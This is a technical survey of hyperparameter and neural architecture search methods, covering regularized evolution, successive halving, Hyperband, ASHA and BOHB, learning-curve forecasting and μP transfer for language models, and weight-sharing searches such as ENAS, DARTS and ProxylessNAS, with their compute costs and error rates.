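Evolution was the main rival to reinforcement learning. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, had evolved networks that reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, still short of the 96.0% of a good hand-designed network. A year later, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, ran evolution in the NASNet space. Their algorithm is short:

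1. Train 100 random architectures. These are the first population.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one small random change, either rerouting an input inside a cell or swapping one operation for another.
4. Train the new network, add it to the population and remove the oldest member.
5. Go back to step 2 until 20,000 networks have finished training.

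The method removes the oldest member of the population, whereas evolutionary methods more often remove the worst. Real and colleagues conjecture that removal by age helps because training is noisy, and a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. If the search removes only the worst networks, a lucky one can stay for the whole search and keep producing offspring. With removal by age, a design survives only if its copies also score well when they are trained again. In small-scale tests, removal by age gave significantly better results in four of five settings.

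Real and colleagues then compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search using the same search space and the same code for building, training and scoring networks, which earlier work had not done. They ran five searches with each method. Each search covered 20,000 networks and used 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The fifteen searches come to about 47,000 GPU-days, more than twice as many as Zoph and Le's search used. Before the comparison, Real and colleagues tuned both guided methods, trying five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for the reinforcement-learning controller.

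Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning ended with about the same accuracy, and both beat random search. Elsken and colleagues put the gap at about 2 percentage points for the small networks used during the search. The gap was only about half a point for the networks that matter, the full-size ones that Real and colleagues built from the best cells, with an error of about 4% for random search and 3.5% for the other two methods.

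The one-eighth reduction in errors held over repeated searches, but it was small next to the effects of the other decisions. The best network found by evolution, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet of the same size. On ImageNet, their accuracies were 82.8% and 82.7%. Real and colleagues then enlarged AmoebaNet-A from 87 million weights to 469 million and set a record of 83.9%. Enlarging the network added 1.1 points, compared with 0.1 from switching from reinforcement learning to evolution.

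The experiment still doesn't establish a compute multiplier. Real and colleagues estimate that evolution reached half of the maximum accuracy in about half the time, but they don't give a general speedup because it depends so much on the target accuracy. They also concede that random search might find equally good networks if it ran for a very long time, which nobody tested. The compute was not exactly equal either, because every method trained the same number of networks but those chosen by reinforcement learning each needed more computation.

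Two other comparisons from these years gave similar results. *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (Liu, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) used evolution to search a different space, also modelled on the repeated blocks of human designs. The search took 36 hours, but an hour of random search gave a network only 0.3 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points less accurate on ImageNet. Elsken and colleagues give the gaps as 0.15 and 0.7 points, which are still small for a 36-fold difference in search time.

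*Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured a multiplier relative to reinforcement learning, not random search. Its method trains a model to predict the accuracy of untested cells and uses the predictions to decide which ones to train. One version needed about half as many networks as reinforcement learning in the same space, and a fifth as many training examples. Better selection accounts for a factor of about 2 in that fivefold saving. The rest comes from omitting the reinforcement learning method's final step, which trains its top 250 networks for 300 epochs each.

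### What the searches cost

The compute figures below are the number of GPUs times the number of days, divided by the number of networks. The error rates are for CIFAR-10 without cutout.

| Search | GPUs × days | GPU-days | Chip | Networks trained | GPU-hours per network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 10 × 8–10 | 80–100 | not stated | 2,700 | 0.7–0.9 | 6.92% |
| Zoph and Le | 800 × 28 | 22,400 | K40 | 12,800 | 42 | 3.65% |
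| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet) | 500 × 4 | 2,000 | P100 | 20,000 | 2.4 | 3.41% |
| Real and colleagues (AmoebaNet) | 450 × 7 | 3,150 | K40 | 20,000 | 3.8 | 3.34% |

Zoph and Le's search used well over 200 times as much processor time as Baker and colleagues'. It trained nearly five times as many networks, and each network took around 50 times as much processor time.

Some papers report these figures in the wrong unit. The NASNet paper labels 22,400 and 2,000 as "GPU-hours", but both are the number of GPUs multiplied by days. The first is equivalent to 537,600 GPU-hours. Dong and Yang write in their abstract that earlier searches took more than 3,000 GPU-hours, but their table lists 450 GPUs for seven days, which is 75,600 GPU-hours. Comparing the abstract's figure with the four GPU-hours of their new method therefore understates the difference by a factor of about 24. *NSGA-Net* (Lu, Whalen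 and colleagues, 2018) gives 3,150 and 2,000 in the correct unit, GPU-days.

The inputs are uncertain too. Zoph and Le do not say how long their search ran. The figure of 28 days comes from the NASNet paper, which they co-wrote, and is repeated in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (Cassimon, Mercelis and Mets, 2024). Elsken and colleagues give three to four weeks, and White and colleagues give two weeks, which would halve the total to 11,200 GPU-days. The NASNet search used 500 GPUs according to the paper's main text but 450 according to its appendix, so some tables list 1,800 GPU-days for it.

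These comparisons also depend on the chips used. Real and colleagues note that a P100 can be twice as fast as a K40. On that basis, the NASNet search used the equivalent of up to 4,000 K40-days, which would be more compute than the AmoebaNet search used, even though NASNet's took a third fewer GPU-days. Zoph and Le's search would have used between 5 and 6 times as much compute as NASNet's, rather than 11 times as much.

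Few groups could repeat work on this scale. Zoph and Le's search would have taken about six years on the ten GPUs that Baker and colleagues used, and a single AmoebaNet search would have taken more than ten months. Most later work aimed to reduce the computation needed for each evaluation, either by stopping weak runs early or by letting candidate networks share weights, as the 2018 methods ENAS and DARTS did.

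## 2016 to 2020: stopping weak runs early

The main algorithms for stopping weak runs build on successive halving, which trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats until at least one has trained for the full time. Karnin and colleagues devised the procedure in 2013 for finding the best of several options with random payoffs, and Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to hyperparameters in 2015. The original version keeps half of the configurations in each round. Later versions usually keep a third or a quarter (a reduction factor of 3 or 4).

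Suppose a search starts with 81 random configurations, has a reduction factor of 3, and allows each run at most 81 units of training. A unit might be one pass through the training data.

| Round | Configurations | Units per configuration | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search takes 405 units, as much as five full runs. Training all 81 configurations in full would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. In the table, training starts from scratch in every round. If the survivors continue from their saved weights, the total falls to 297 units.

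### How much training a reliable ranking needs

Stopping runs early is useful only if the best configuration survives. Suppose two configurations would end with errors of 10% and 14%. Once both are less than 2 points from their final values, their current order matches their final order. In general, partial results rank two configurations correctly when each error is within less than half the final gap of its final value, so configurations with similar final errors need more training to tell apart.

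Jamieson and Talwalkar turned this into a guarantee. Let tᵢ be the amount of training that separates configuration i from the best one in this sense. Successive halving is certain to return the best of n configurations if its total budget B satisfies

B > 2⌈log₂ n⌉ × (n + t₂ + t₃ + … + tₙ)

Giving all n configurations the same amount of training requires n times the largest tᵢ, which is the training needed to distinguish the best configuration from its closest rival. With 64 configurations, if one needs 1,000 units to be distinguished from the best and the other 62 need 10 each, equal training requires 64,000 units and successive halving about 20,200. In tests on real problems, successive halving typically reached accuracy comparable to that of the baseline methods in about a tenth of the time.

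The algorithm does not require the values of tᵢ, which are unknown. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that a curve may take arbitrarily long to settle, so no one can rule out that a discarded configuration would have turned out best.

### Hyperband

Successive halving leaves the user to decide whether to use a fixed budget to start many configurations with very short runs or a few with long ones. Many short runs are better when good configurations are rare and show their quality early, while long runs are better when the learning curves take time to separate. The user rarely knows in advance which is the case.

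Li and colleagues designed Hyperband to try a range of answers. It runs successive halving several times, and each of these runs, called a bracket, starts with fewer configurations and longer training than the one before. For a maximum of R units and a reduction factor of η, the steps are:

1. Set s to the largest whole number for which η^s is no more than R.
2. Draw a set of random configurations, about η^s of them when s is large.
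3. Run successive halving on them, starting with R/η^s units each.
4. Lower s by 1 and go back to step 2, stopping after s = 0.

Li and colleagues' worked example uses the same values as before, R = 81 and η = 3.

| Bracket (s) | Starting configurations | Starting units each | Rounds | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1 | 5 | 405 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 324 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 1 | 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
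| 0 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 405 |

Bracket 0 is ordinary random search. The whole pass tests 128 configurations for 1,701 units, enough for 21 full runs. When Li and colleagues tuned a small digit-recognition network with these settings, bracket 3 did best on average, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to choose the best bracket in advance.

Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs a budget only logarithmic factors larger than that of successive halving with the best possible starting numbers, even though Hyperband does not know how quickly the curves settle or how rare good configurations are. They also compare successive halving with equal training under simple assumptions about both quantities. In one such case, getting twice as close to the best possible error takes 16 times the budget with equal training and about 4 times with successive halving. The budget for equal training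 grows with the number of configurations that must be sampled to find a good one, multiplied by the training each needs before a good one can be recognised, while the budget for successive halving grows roughly with the larger of the two.

### What Hyperband saved

The measured gains varied widely. On the image-recognition network with eight hyperparameters, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. It was also more than ten times as fast as the standard Bayesian methods on two of the three data sets. On the third, photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian methods were competitive with Hyperband. A version of SMAC with its own early-stopping rule did better than Hyperband on the house numbers, but overall it was at most seven times as fast as random search.

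Hyperband's largest gain came on a kernel classifier, a method that compares each new example with the training examples. Hyperband rationed training images, so weak configurations were trained on only a small part of the data. The classifier's training time grows with the square of the number of images, so training on small samples was especially quick. The first bracket tested more than 250 configurations in about 20 minutes, while the other methods tested three. Hyperband was 70 times as fast as random search and 30 times as fast as Bayesian optimisation. On a related problem with only three hyperparameters, it was six times as fast as random search, probably because random draws already covered such a small space fairly well.

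Early stopping saved little time on the 117 data sets of the auto-sklearn benchmark, because many of the models trained in seconds and starting a run took much of its total time. Hyperband ranked ahead of random search on test error there but behind the Bayesian methods. On the 21 data sets where training on smaller samples was noticeably faster, Hyperband ranked first, very slightly ahead of random search with twice the budget.

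Hyperband draws its configurations at random, so none of these gains came from choosing better ones to try. Li and colleagues would have gotten even better results in most of the experiments by repeating only the most aggressive bracket, but they could not have known that beforehand.

### ASHA

Successive halving wastes time on a large cluster. Every configuration in a round has to finish before the program can rank them, so a single slow run can leave hundreds of processors idle. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced asynchronous successive halving (ASHA), which removes this wait. Whenever a processor becomes free, ASHA looks for a configuration in the top fraction of those that have finished its round so far and promotes it to the next round. If there is none, ASHA starts a new random configuration.

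ASHA promotes some configurations by mistake, because better ones finish later. Liam Li and colleagues expect roughly √n mistaken promotions among n configurations, or about 100 in 10,000. On a single processor, ASHA and ordinary successive halving performed about equally well.

With 25 processors, ASHA found a good configuration 1.5 times as fast as ordinary successive halving on one image-recognition task. Its lead was clearer on another task, where a full run took 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 27, so ordinary successive halving often had to wait for slow runs. Franceschi and colleagues also report that ASHA often does significantly better than the versions that wait. ASHA saves elapsed time by keeping the processors busy, but this does not reduce the total computation a search needs.

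In the largest test, which used 500 processors to tune a recurrent language model, ASHA reached a perplexity below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, which uses past results to choose configurations. But Liam Li and colleagues had to run Vizier without its early-stopping rule because the rule's code had a bug. The test therefore compared guided choice without early stopping to random choice with it. A few configurations with very high perplexities also disrupted Vizier's statistical model, even after the team capped scores at 1,000.

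### BOHB and the value of guided choice

*BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) combined early stopping with guided choice. It keeps Hyperband's brackets but picks most of the starting configurations with a model similar to TPE, which favours configurations that resemble past successes. The model uses results from the longest training budget for which it has enough of them, so full-length results gradually replace misleading early ones. BOHB still draws a fixed share of configurations at random, which limits how much a poor model can slow the search. If that share is a third and there are five brackets, BOHB is at most 3 × 5 = 15 times slower than random search.

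Since BOHB and Hyperband differ mainly in how they choose configurations, comparing them shows what the guidance adds. Falkner and colleagues tuned six hyperparameters of small neural networks on six data sets. To afford many repetitions, they replaced the training runs with a model that predicted each run's score from stored results. The methods compared as follows:

- Hyperband was about three times as fast as random search at first, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and the two ended close together.
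- BOHB started exactly like Hyperband, then reached Hyperband's final result 100 times sooner.
- TPE and the Gaussian process, which had no early stopping, started slowly but overtook Hyperband in the end. Their speed-up over random search was similar to BOHB's over Hyperband.

In this experiment, early stopping improved efficiency by a factor of about 3 with a small budget, and guided choice improved it by a factor of up to 100 with a large one. The two figures are for different target scores, and the gain from a guided method tends to grow as the target gets harder.

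Liam Li and colleagues found much less benefit from guidance. They gave BOHB and successive halving the same stopping schedule, so that only the choice of configurations differed, and tuned two image-recognition networks with real training runs. On a single processor, successive halving was competitive with BOHB for both networks. With 25 processors, BOHB found a slightly better final configuration for one network but did worse than successive halving on the other, because it tended to choose configurations that took longer to train. The two methods' final results were almost identical in two architecture spaces. Guidance seems to help most in long searches for the last small improvements, and many practical searches end sooner.

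BOHB can also be compared with the architecture searches of the same years, because Falkner and colleagues used it to tune a residual network, a standard architecture designed by people. They tuned the learning rate, momentum (how far past steps influence the next one), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch size (the number of examples per training step). The search took 33 GPU-days and reached an error of 2.78% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le's search had used nearly 700 times as many GPU-days to reach 3.65%. The best NASNet was more accurate, at 2.40%, but took about 60 times as much compute to find as BOHB used. The residual network was trained with newer techniques, including cutout, so tuning does not explain all of its improvement over Zoph and Le's result.

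### When early results mislead

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training or data. Early stopping fails when these curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which presents a database of such curves, tested successive halving on two groups of five learning algorithms, with the amount of training data as the budget. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but made significantly worse choices in the group whose curves often crossed.

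Some hyperparameters make crossing likely because their best values change with the budget. Deeper decision trees, for example, suit larger data sets, so a shallow tree may win on a small sample and lose on the full data. Li and colleagues recommend replacing such settings where possible. The program can tune the minimum number of examples at the end of each branch instead of the tree's depth, since the best minimum depends less on the size of the data set.

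Guided choice does not remove the problem, because the model learns from the same early results. The 2020 survey *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* notes that BOHB can be slower than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when small budgets are unrepresentative. Falkner and colleagues saw this on an artificial problem with 64 settings, where the small-budget evaluations were so noisy that TPE and SMAC did better than BOHB.

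### Stopping language-model runs early

Training a large language model takes too much computation for a conventional search. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLLMResearch* that a single run takes hundreds of GPU-hours when training a model with 7 billion weights or training on 20 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Developers can do only a few runs at that size, so they need to learn as much as possible from partial runs and small models.

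Simply keeping the current leader is unreliable. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, compared different batch sizes and found that the curves crossed when they kept the weight decay constant, which is standard practice. They traced this to a quantity they call the timescale:

τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total training tokens)

τ measures how much of the training run the model's weights effectively average over, and it affects how much of the improvement comes early. Doubling the batch size alone doubles τ and changes the shape of the training curve. When Bergsma and colleagues also doubled the weight decay to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in order, and they could identify the best batch size after about 25% of training.

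This does not work when the aim is to tune τ itself, for example by trying different weight decays. For such cases, Bergsma and colleagues predicted each run's final loss, the error measure that training reduces. They learned the typical shape of the loss curve from models with 111 million weights, then fitted it to the partial curves of larger models. At 1.7 billion weights, the prediction could pick a setting after 30% of training whose final loss was almost the best, while choosing the run with the lowest current loss failed. At 3.3 billion weights, the prediction needed only 10% of training, and choosing the run with the lowest current loss also worked at first.

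In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make such forecasts. They collected 682 real training runs and gave the models the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of ordinary training, while a curve-fitting program given only the numbers scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13.

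Zhao and colleagues then replayed ten sets of runs from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. After 20% of training, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run per set to continue. On average, the gap between its pick's final loss and the best in the set was within 1% of the set's range of final losses. To do as well, a simple early-stopping program that kept the current leaders had to continue a quarter of the runs in one project's sets and half in another's. Compared with that program, the model's forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget in the first project and 42.6% in the second. They saved nothing on fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task, or on reinforcement learning.

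In a further test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, the only part observed. The early curves could not show the change's effect, so choosing the current leader picked the better of two runs 46% of the time, close to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Both were much worse at spotting runs that were about to fail. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, no general-purpose monitor caught half of the failures in advance.

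### Small models as guides to large ones

Developers can also tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, meaning that its layers have more units. In 2021 Yang and colleagues proposed μP, which scales the layers' starting weights and learning rates according to width so that training behaves similarly at every width. In their main test, which *σTransfer* (2026) summarises, they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% of the compute needed to train the large model once, whereas searching on the large model itself would have taken at least one full run per configuration.

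The method has limits. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) lists learning rates, starting weights, momentum and weight decay among the settings that carry over, but does not guarantee this for the architecture, batch size or length of training. Even weight decay is doubtful, since *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which the method's benefit appeared mainly early in training unless weight decay was adjusted. In image-recognition experiments, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP worked well for wider networks about as deep as the small one, but not for a much deeper one.

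Training length is a particular difficulty because small-scale tuning relies on short runs to save compute. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings must be adjusted for longer training. Large models may train on trillions of tokens, and according to *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), searching for a learning rate over 10 trillion tokens takes a prohibitive amount of compute even with a small model. Its solution is to transfer the learning rate in two steps, one for model size and one for the number of tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a related formula, the Step Law, that predicts the best learning rate and batch size from the number of weights and the amount of data.

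Guo and colleagues trained a language model to do this kind of extrapolation. It learned from experiments with up to 3 billion weights and 10 billion tokens, and then had to choose settings for runs with up to 7 billion weights and 20 billion tokens. The stored results behind this work took more than a million GPU-hours to produce.

Small runs can also help developers choose training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how data sets ranked when used to train small language models and individually tuned large ones. The rank correlation stayed above 0.90 across different batch sizes, weight decays and amounts of training, as long as the small models used a low learning rate.

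## 2018 to 2020: sharing weights between candidate networks

Stopping weak runs early still requires training every candidate separately, if only briefly. The architecture searches of 2016 and 2017 trained thousands of networks, recorded a score for each and threw the trained weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, called this the bottleneck of the approach. Their method, ENAS, keeps one set of weights that all candidates share, so it can score a new candidate without training it first.

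The earlier *SMASH* (2017) had also avoided training each candidate, by training one network, called a hypernetwork, to generate weights for any architecture in the search space. It then drew a large random sample of architectures, scored each with its generated weights and kept the best. White and colleagues count it among the first searches to rely on a single trained model. The search took 1.5 GPU-days and reached an error of 4.03% on CIFAR-10. Pham and colleagues objected that a hypernetwork can generate only a restricted family of weights, and that the search therefore favours architectures that do well with those weights.

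### ENAS: every candidate is part of one large network

ENAS starts from a large network that contains every operation the search may choose at each position, each with its own weights. A candidate is a path through this network, so two candidates that both apply a 3-by-3 convolution at layer 4 use the same filters there. The search space for whole networks had 12 layers with six possible operations each. Including the choice of skip connections, it contained about 1.6 × 10²⁹ candidates, but the large network needed only 6 × 12 = 72 sets of weights for its operations.

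The search strategy is much the same as Zoph and Le's, a recurrent controller trained with REINFORCE. For image networks, the search alternates between the weights and the controller:

1. Hold the controller fixed and go once through the 45,000 training images in batches of 128. For each batch, the controller draws one architecture, and an ordinary training step updates the weights on its path.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the controller, typically 2,000 times. Its reward is the accuracy of the architectures it draws, each measured on a single batch of validation images.
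3. Repeat both steps for 310 rounds.
4. Draw several architectures from the trained controller, score them with the shared weights, and train only the best one from scratch.

Pham and colleagues ran every search in under 16 hours on one GTX 1080Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming. The search for whole networks took about 7 hours and produced a network with an error of 4.23%, or 3.87% with more filters. The search for cells took 11.5 hours and produced a network with an error of 3.54%, or 2.89% with cutout. A NASNet of similar size had an error of 3.41%, or 2.65% with cutout. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to the last step of the NASNet search, which trained many of the top candidates in full before choosing one.

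"Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" reports that ENAS reduced the computation needed for a search by a factor of more than 1,000, which is a cautious figure. The NASNet search took between 32,400 and 43,200 GPU-hours by the paper's count, at least 2,800 times as many as the ENAS cell search. For whole networks, the paper reports a reduction by a factor of more than 50,000 compared with Zoph and Le's original search. None of these ratios adjusts for differences between chips.

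There is less evidence that the controller chose well. Pham and colleagues trained one randomly drawn pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, but a single draw is a much weaker baseline than a full random search. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) also points out that when candidates share weights, none of them gets the weights that would suit it best. Later tests cast doubt on whether shared weights even rank candidates correctly.

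### DARTS: turning the choice into a matter of degree

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) dropped the controller. Its method, differentiable architecture search, runs all the candidate operations at once and learns how much of each to use. Like the NASNet search, it searches for cells. Each cell has four internal nodes, and each node takes input from the two preceding cells and from every earlier node, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 connections. Each connection has eight options: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection.

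During the search, a connection applies a weighted mixture of all eight operations to its input x:

ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

A function called a softmax turns the numbers α into the shares p, which are all positive and add up to 1. For example, if three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in α now causes a small change in the network's error, so the program can calculate which way to move each α, just as ordinary training does for weights. The two types of cell have 2 × 14 × 8 = 224 of these architecture parameters in all.

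The weights w and the architecture parameters α have different goals. The weights should fit the training data, while the architecture should do well on validation data once its weights have been trained:

minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

Here L_train and L_val are the losses on the two halves of the original training images. Solving this exactly would mean training the network to completion after every change to α. Liu and colleagues replace the complete training with a single step of size ξ:

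w′ = w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α)

They then move α against the slope of L_val(w′, α), which by the chain rule is

∇_α L_val(w′, α) − ξ ∇²_{α,w} L_train(w, α) ∇_{w′} L_val(w′, α)

The first term is the direct effect of the architecture on the validation loss. The second is its indirect effect, through the change it causes in the weights. Calculating the second term directly would take a huge table of second derivatives, with an entry for every pairing of an architecture parameter with a weight. Instead, the program shifts the weights slightly in each direction, to w⁺ and w⁻, and uses the difference between two ordinary slopes:

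[∇_α L_train(w⁺, α) − ∇_α L_train(w⁻, α)] / 2ε, where w^± = w ± ε ∇_{w′} L_val(w′, α)

This is the second-order version of DARTS. The first-order version sets ξ to 0, which removes the indirect effect and makes the search faster.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one weight and one architecture parameter, L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. Training always brings w to α, so the validation loss after training is (α − 1)², and the best α is 1. The first-order version treats w as fixed when it computes the slope of the validation loss with respect to α, which gives w − 2, so it keeps raising α until both α and w reach 2, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. With ξ = 0.5, the single training step takes w exactly to α, and the search finds α = 1.

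A mixture of eight operations is too slow to use as a finished network, so the last step picks single operations. For each node, the program keeps the two strongest operations other than zero, each from a different input, and discards the rest along with the weights. Liu and colleagues then stacked 20 copies of the resulting cells and trained this network from scratch for 600 epochs.

### What the gradients added

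A second-order search took one day on a single GTX 1080Ti. Liu and colleagues ran four and picked the best cell after short training runs, so they report a search time of 4 GPU-days, with an error of 2.76% using cutout. Four first-order searches took 1.5 GPU-days and gave an error of 3.00%. Choosing between the four cells took another GPU-day, and training the final network took 1.5 more. Later tables often give the time for one search instead. *PC-DARTS* (2019), for example, lists 1 GPU-day for the second-order search and 0.4 for the first-order search.

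ENAS needed no more compute than DARTS, even though it did not use the gradients that Liu and colleagues credit for DARTS's efficiency. The two methods have weight sharing in common. The DARTS paper's comparison at 4 GPU-days gives a better idea of what the gradients contributed. ENAS, run eight times from its public code, reached an error of 2.91%, only 0.15 points above DARTS. Random search, which trained 24 cells for 100 epochs each and kept the best, reached 3.29%. Liu and colleagues took random search's strong result as a sign of how much search-space design matters.

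On Penn Treebank, DARTS took one GPU-day to find a recurrent cell with a perplexity of 55.7, compared with 59.4 for the best of eight random cells. The ENAS cell had a published perplexity of 55.8, but when Liu and colleagues trained it in their own set-up, it reached only 58.6, about the same as a well-tuned LSTM.

The architecture and the weights had to be fitted to separate data. When Liu and colleagues fitted the architecture parameters α and the weights to the same images, the error rose to 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the update schedule, which was worse than random search in both cases.

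### When skip connections take over

Other researchers soon found that DARTS often failed outside the setting it was tuned for. It selected more skip connections the longer it ran. Skip connections have no weights to train, so a cell full of them can learn very little.

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, reproduced the failure in four reduced search spaces on three image data sets. One space offered only a 3-by-3 convolution or a skip connection, the two most common operations in the cells DARTS originally found. This problem should have been easier than the original, but the search filled the cell with skip connections, and the error on CIFAR-10 averaged 4.42%. Another space offered the convolution or an operation that replaced its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the cell's eight operations.

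Zela and colleagues tested DARTS in a space of just 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best architecture, then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. Meanwhile, the validation error of the large network levelled off at a low value, so it did not reveal the problem. The search was meeting its stated objective of finding a good mixture, but the mixture's score no longer indicated how well the final cell would perform.

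Their diagnosis concerns the curvature of the validation loss around the chosen α. They measured it by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to α. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply in at least one direction. Picking single operations at the end moves α away from where the search left it, which does little harm if the loss is flat there but can raise it sharply if the curvature is high. Across 24 architectures from one of the spaces, the eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the final test error, and when curvature was low, picking single operations never caused a large drop in accuracy.

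Zela and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** The search ends when the eigenvalue, smoothed over time, has grown by more than a third in five epochs, and the program returns the cell from before the rise. On CIFAR-10 this cut the average error from 4.42% to 3.41% in the space with skip connections and from 6.95% to 4.17% in the one with noise.
- **Stronger regularisation.** Larger penalties on the weights, or hiding parts of the images during the search, kept the curvature low and improved the cells.
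- **RobustDARTS.** The program runs four searches with different amounts of regularisation and keeps the best result. With penalties on the weights, it beat standard DARTS in 11 of the 12 combinations of space and data set.

In the full DARTS space, RobustDARTS did no better than DARTS on CIFAR-10, the dataset DARTS was developed for. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reduced the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. Random search with shared weights also beat standard DARTS in nine of the 12 reduced tests.

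However, high curvature does not reliably predict a poor final network. *DARTS-* (2020) compares two searches with similarly high eigenvalues, 0.52 and 0.42, whose final networks had accuracies of 94.84% and 97.58%. A rule based on the eigenvalue could reject the better one. *DARTS-* instead adds an extra skip connection beside each mixture, which smooths the loss during the search.

Researchers also disagreed about why the search favors skip connections. *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to overfitting by the shared weights, which reached 99% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 88% on the validation images. It argues that the later cells extract features less well than the earlier ones, so the search increasingly chooses skip connections for them, which pass the earlier features straight through. Because all normal cells must have the same design,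 the skip connections then spread to the whole network. *Fair DARTS* (2019) blames the softmax, in which one operation can gain only if others lose, and scores each operation independently instead. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) argues that the mistake is to read α as a measure of how much the final network needs an operation, since the two often disagree, and that large α values for skip connections are not a problem in themselves.

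Liang and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, which is to stop the search as soon as a normal cell contains two skip connections. Their program reached an error of 2.32% on CIFAR-10 in less than 0.4 GPU-days. The limit of two came from P-DARTS, another variant, whose designers had removed surplus skip connections by hand. The rule builds in human knowledge about what a good cell looks like, so part of the improvement comes from narrowing the search space. New fixes were still appearing in 2025, when *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* proposed another way to regularise the search.

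### Searching for a particular device

With eight options, running every operation at once takes roughly eight times as much memory as an ordinary network. DARTS therefore searched with a small network on small pictures. *ProxylessNAS* (Cai, Zhu and Han, 2018) removed this limit by activating only one operation per connection at a time, drawn according to the current shares. To update the architecture parameters, the program draws two operations, compares them, and raises the share of one while lowering the share of the other. Memory use falls to that of ordinary training, so the search could work directly on ImageNet and give every layer its own design.

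Cai and colleagues also wanted networks that ran fast on a particular device. Running time has no slope with respect to α, so they used expected running time, which does. If operation j takes F_j milliseconds and has share p_j, a layer's expected time is Σⱼ pⱼFⱼ, which the program can add to the loss. The times came from a prediction model fitted to measurements from a single phone. The phone search took 200 GPU-hours and found a network with 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet and a running time of 78 milliseconds. MobileNetV2, a leading human design for phones, had 72.0% accuracy and a running time of 75 milliseconds. MnasNet, an earlier search for phone networks, trained 8,000 candidates separately, which Cai and colleagues estimate took 40,000 GPU-hours.

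The best design depended on the hardware. The network ProxylessNAS found for a graphics processor took 124 milliseconds to run on a phone, far longer than the one it found for the phone. Each device therefore needed a new search and a newly trained network, which together took about 500 GPU-hours.

Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, trained one large network from which they could extract a finished network for any device. The large network contains about 2 × 10¹⁹ smaller ones that differ in depth, width and filter size. Training them all together from the start makes them interfere with one another, so the team trained the largest first, then gradually included networks with smaller filters, fewer layers and fewer channels. This order raised the accuracy of a network extracted for phones from 72.4% to 76.0%.

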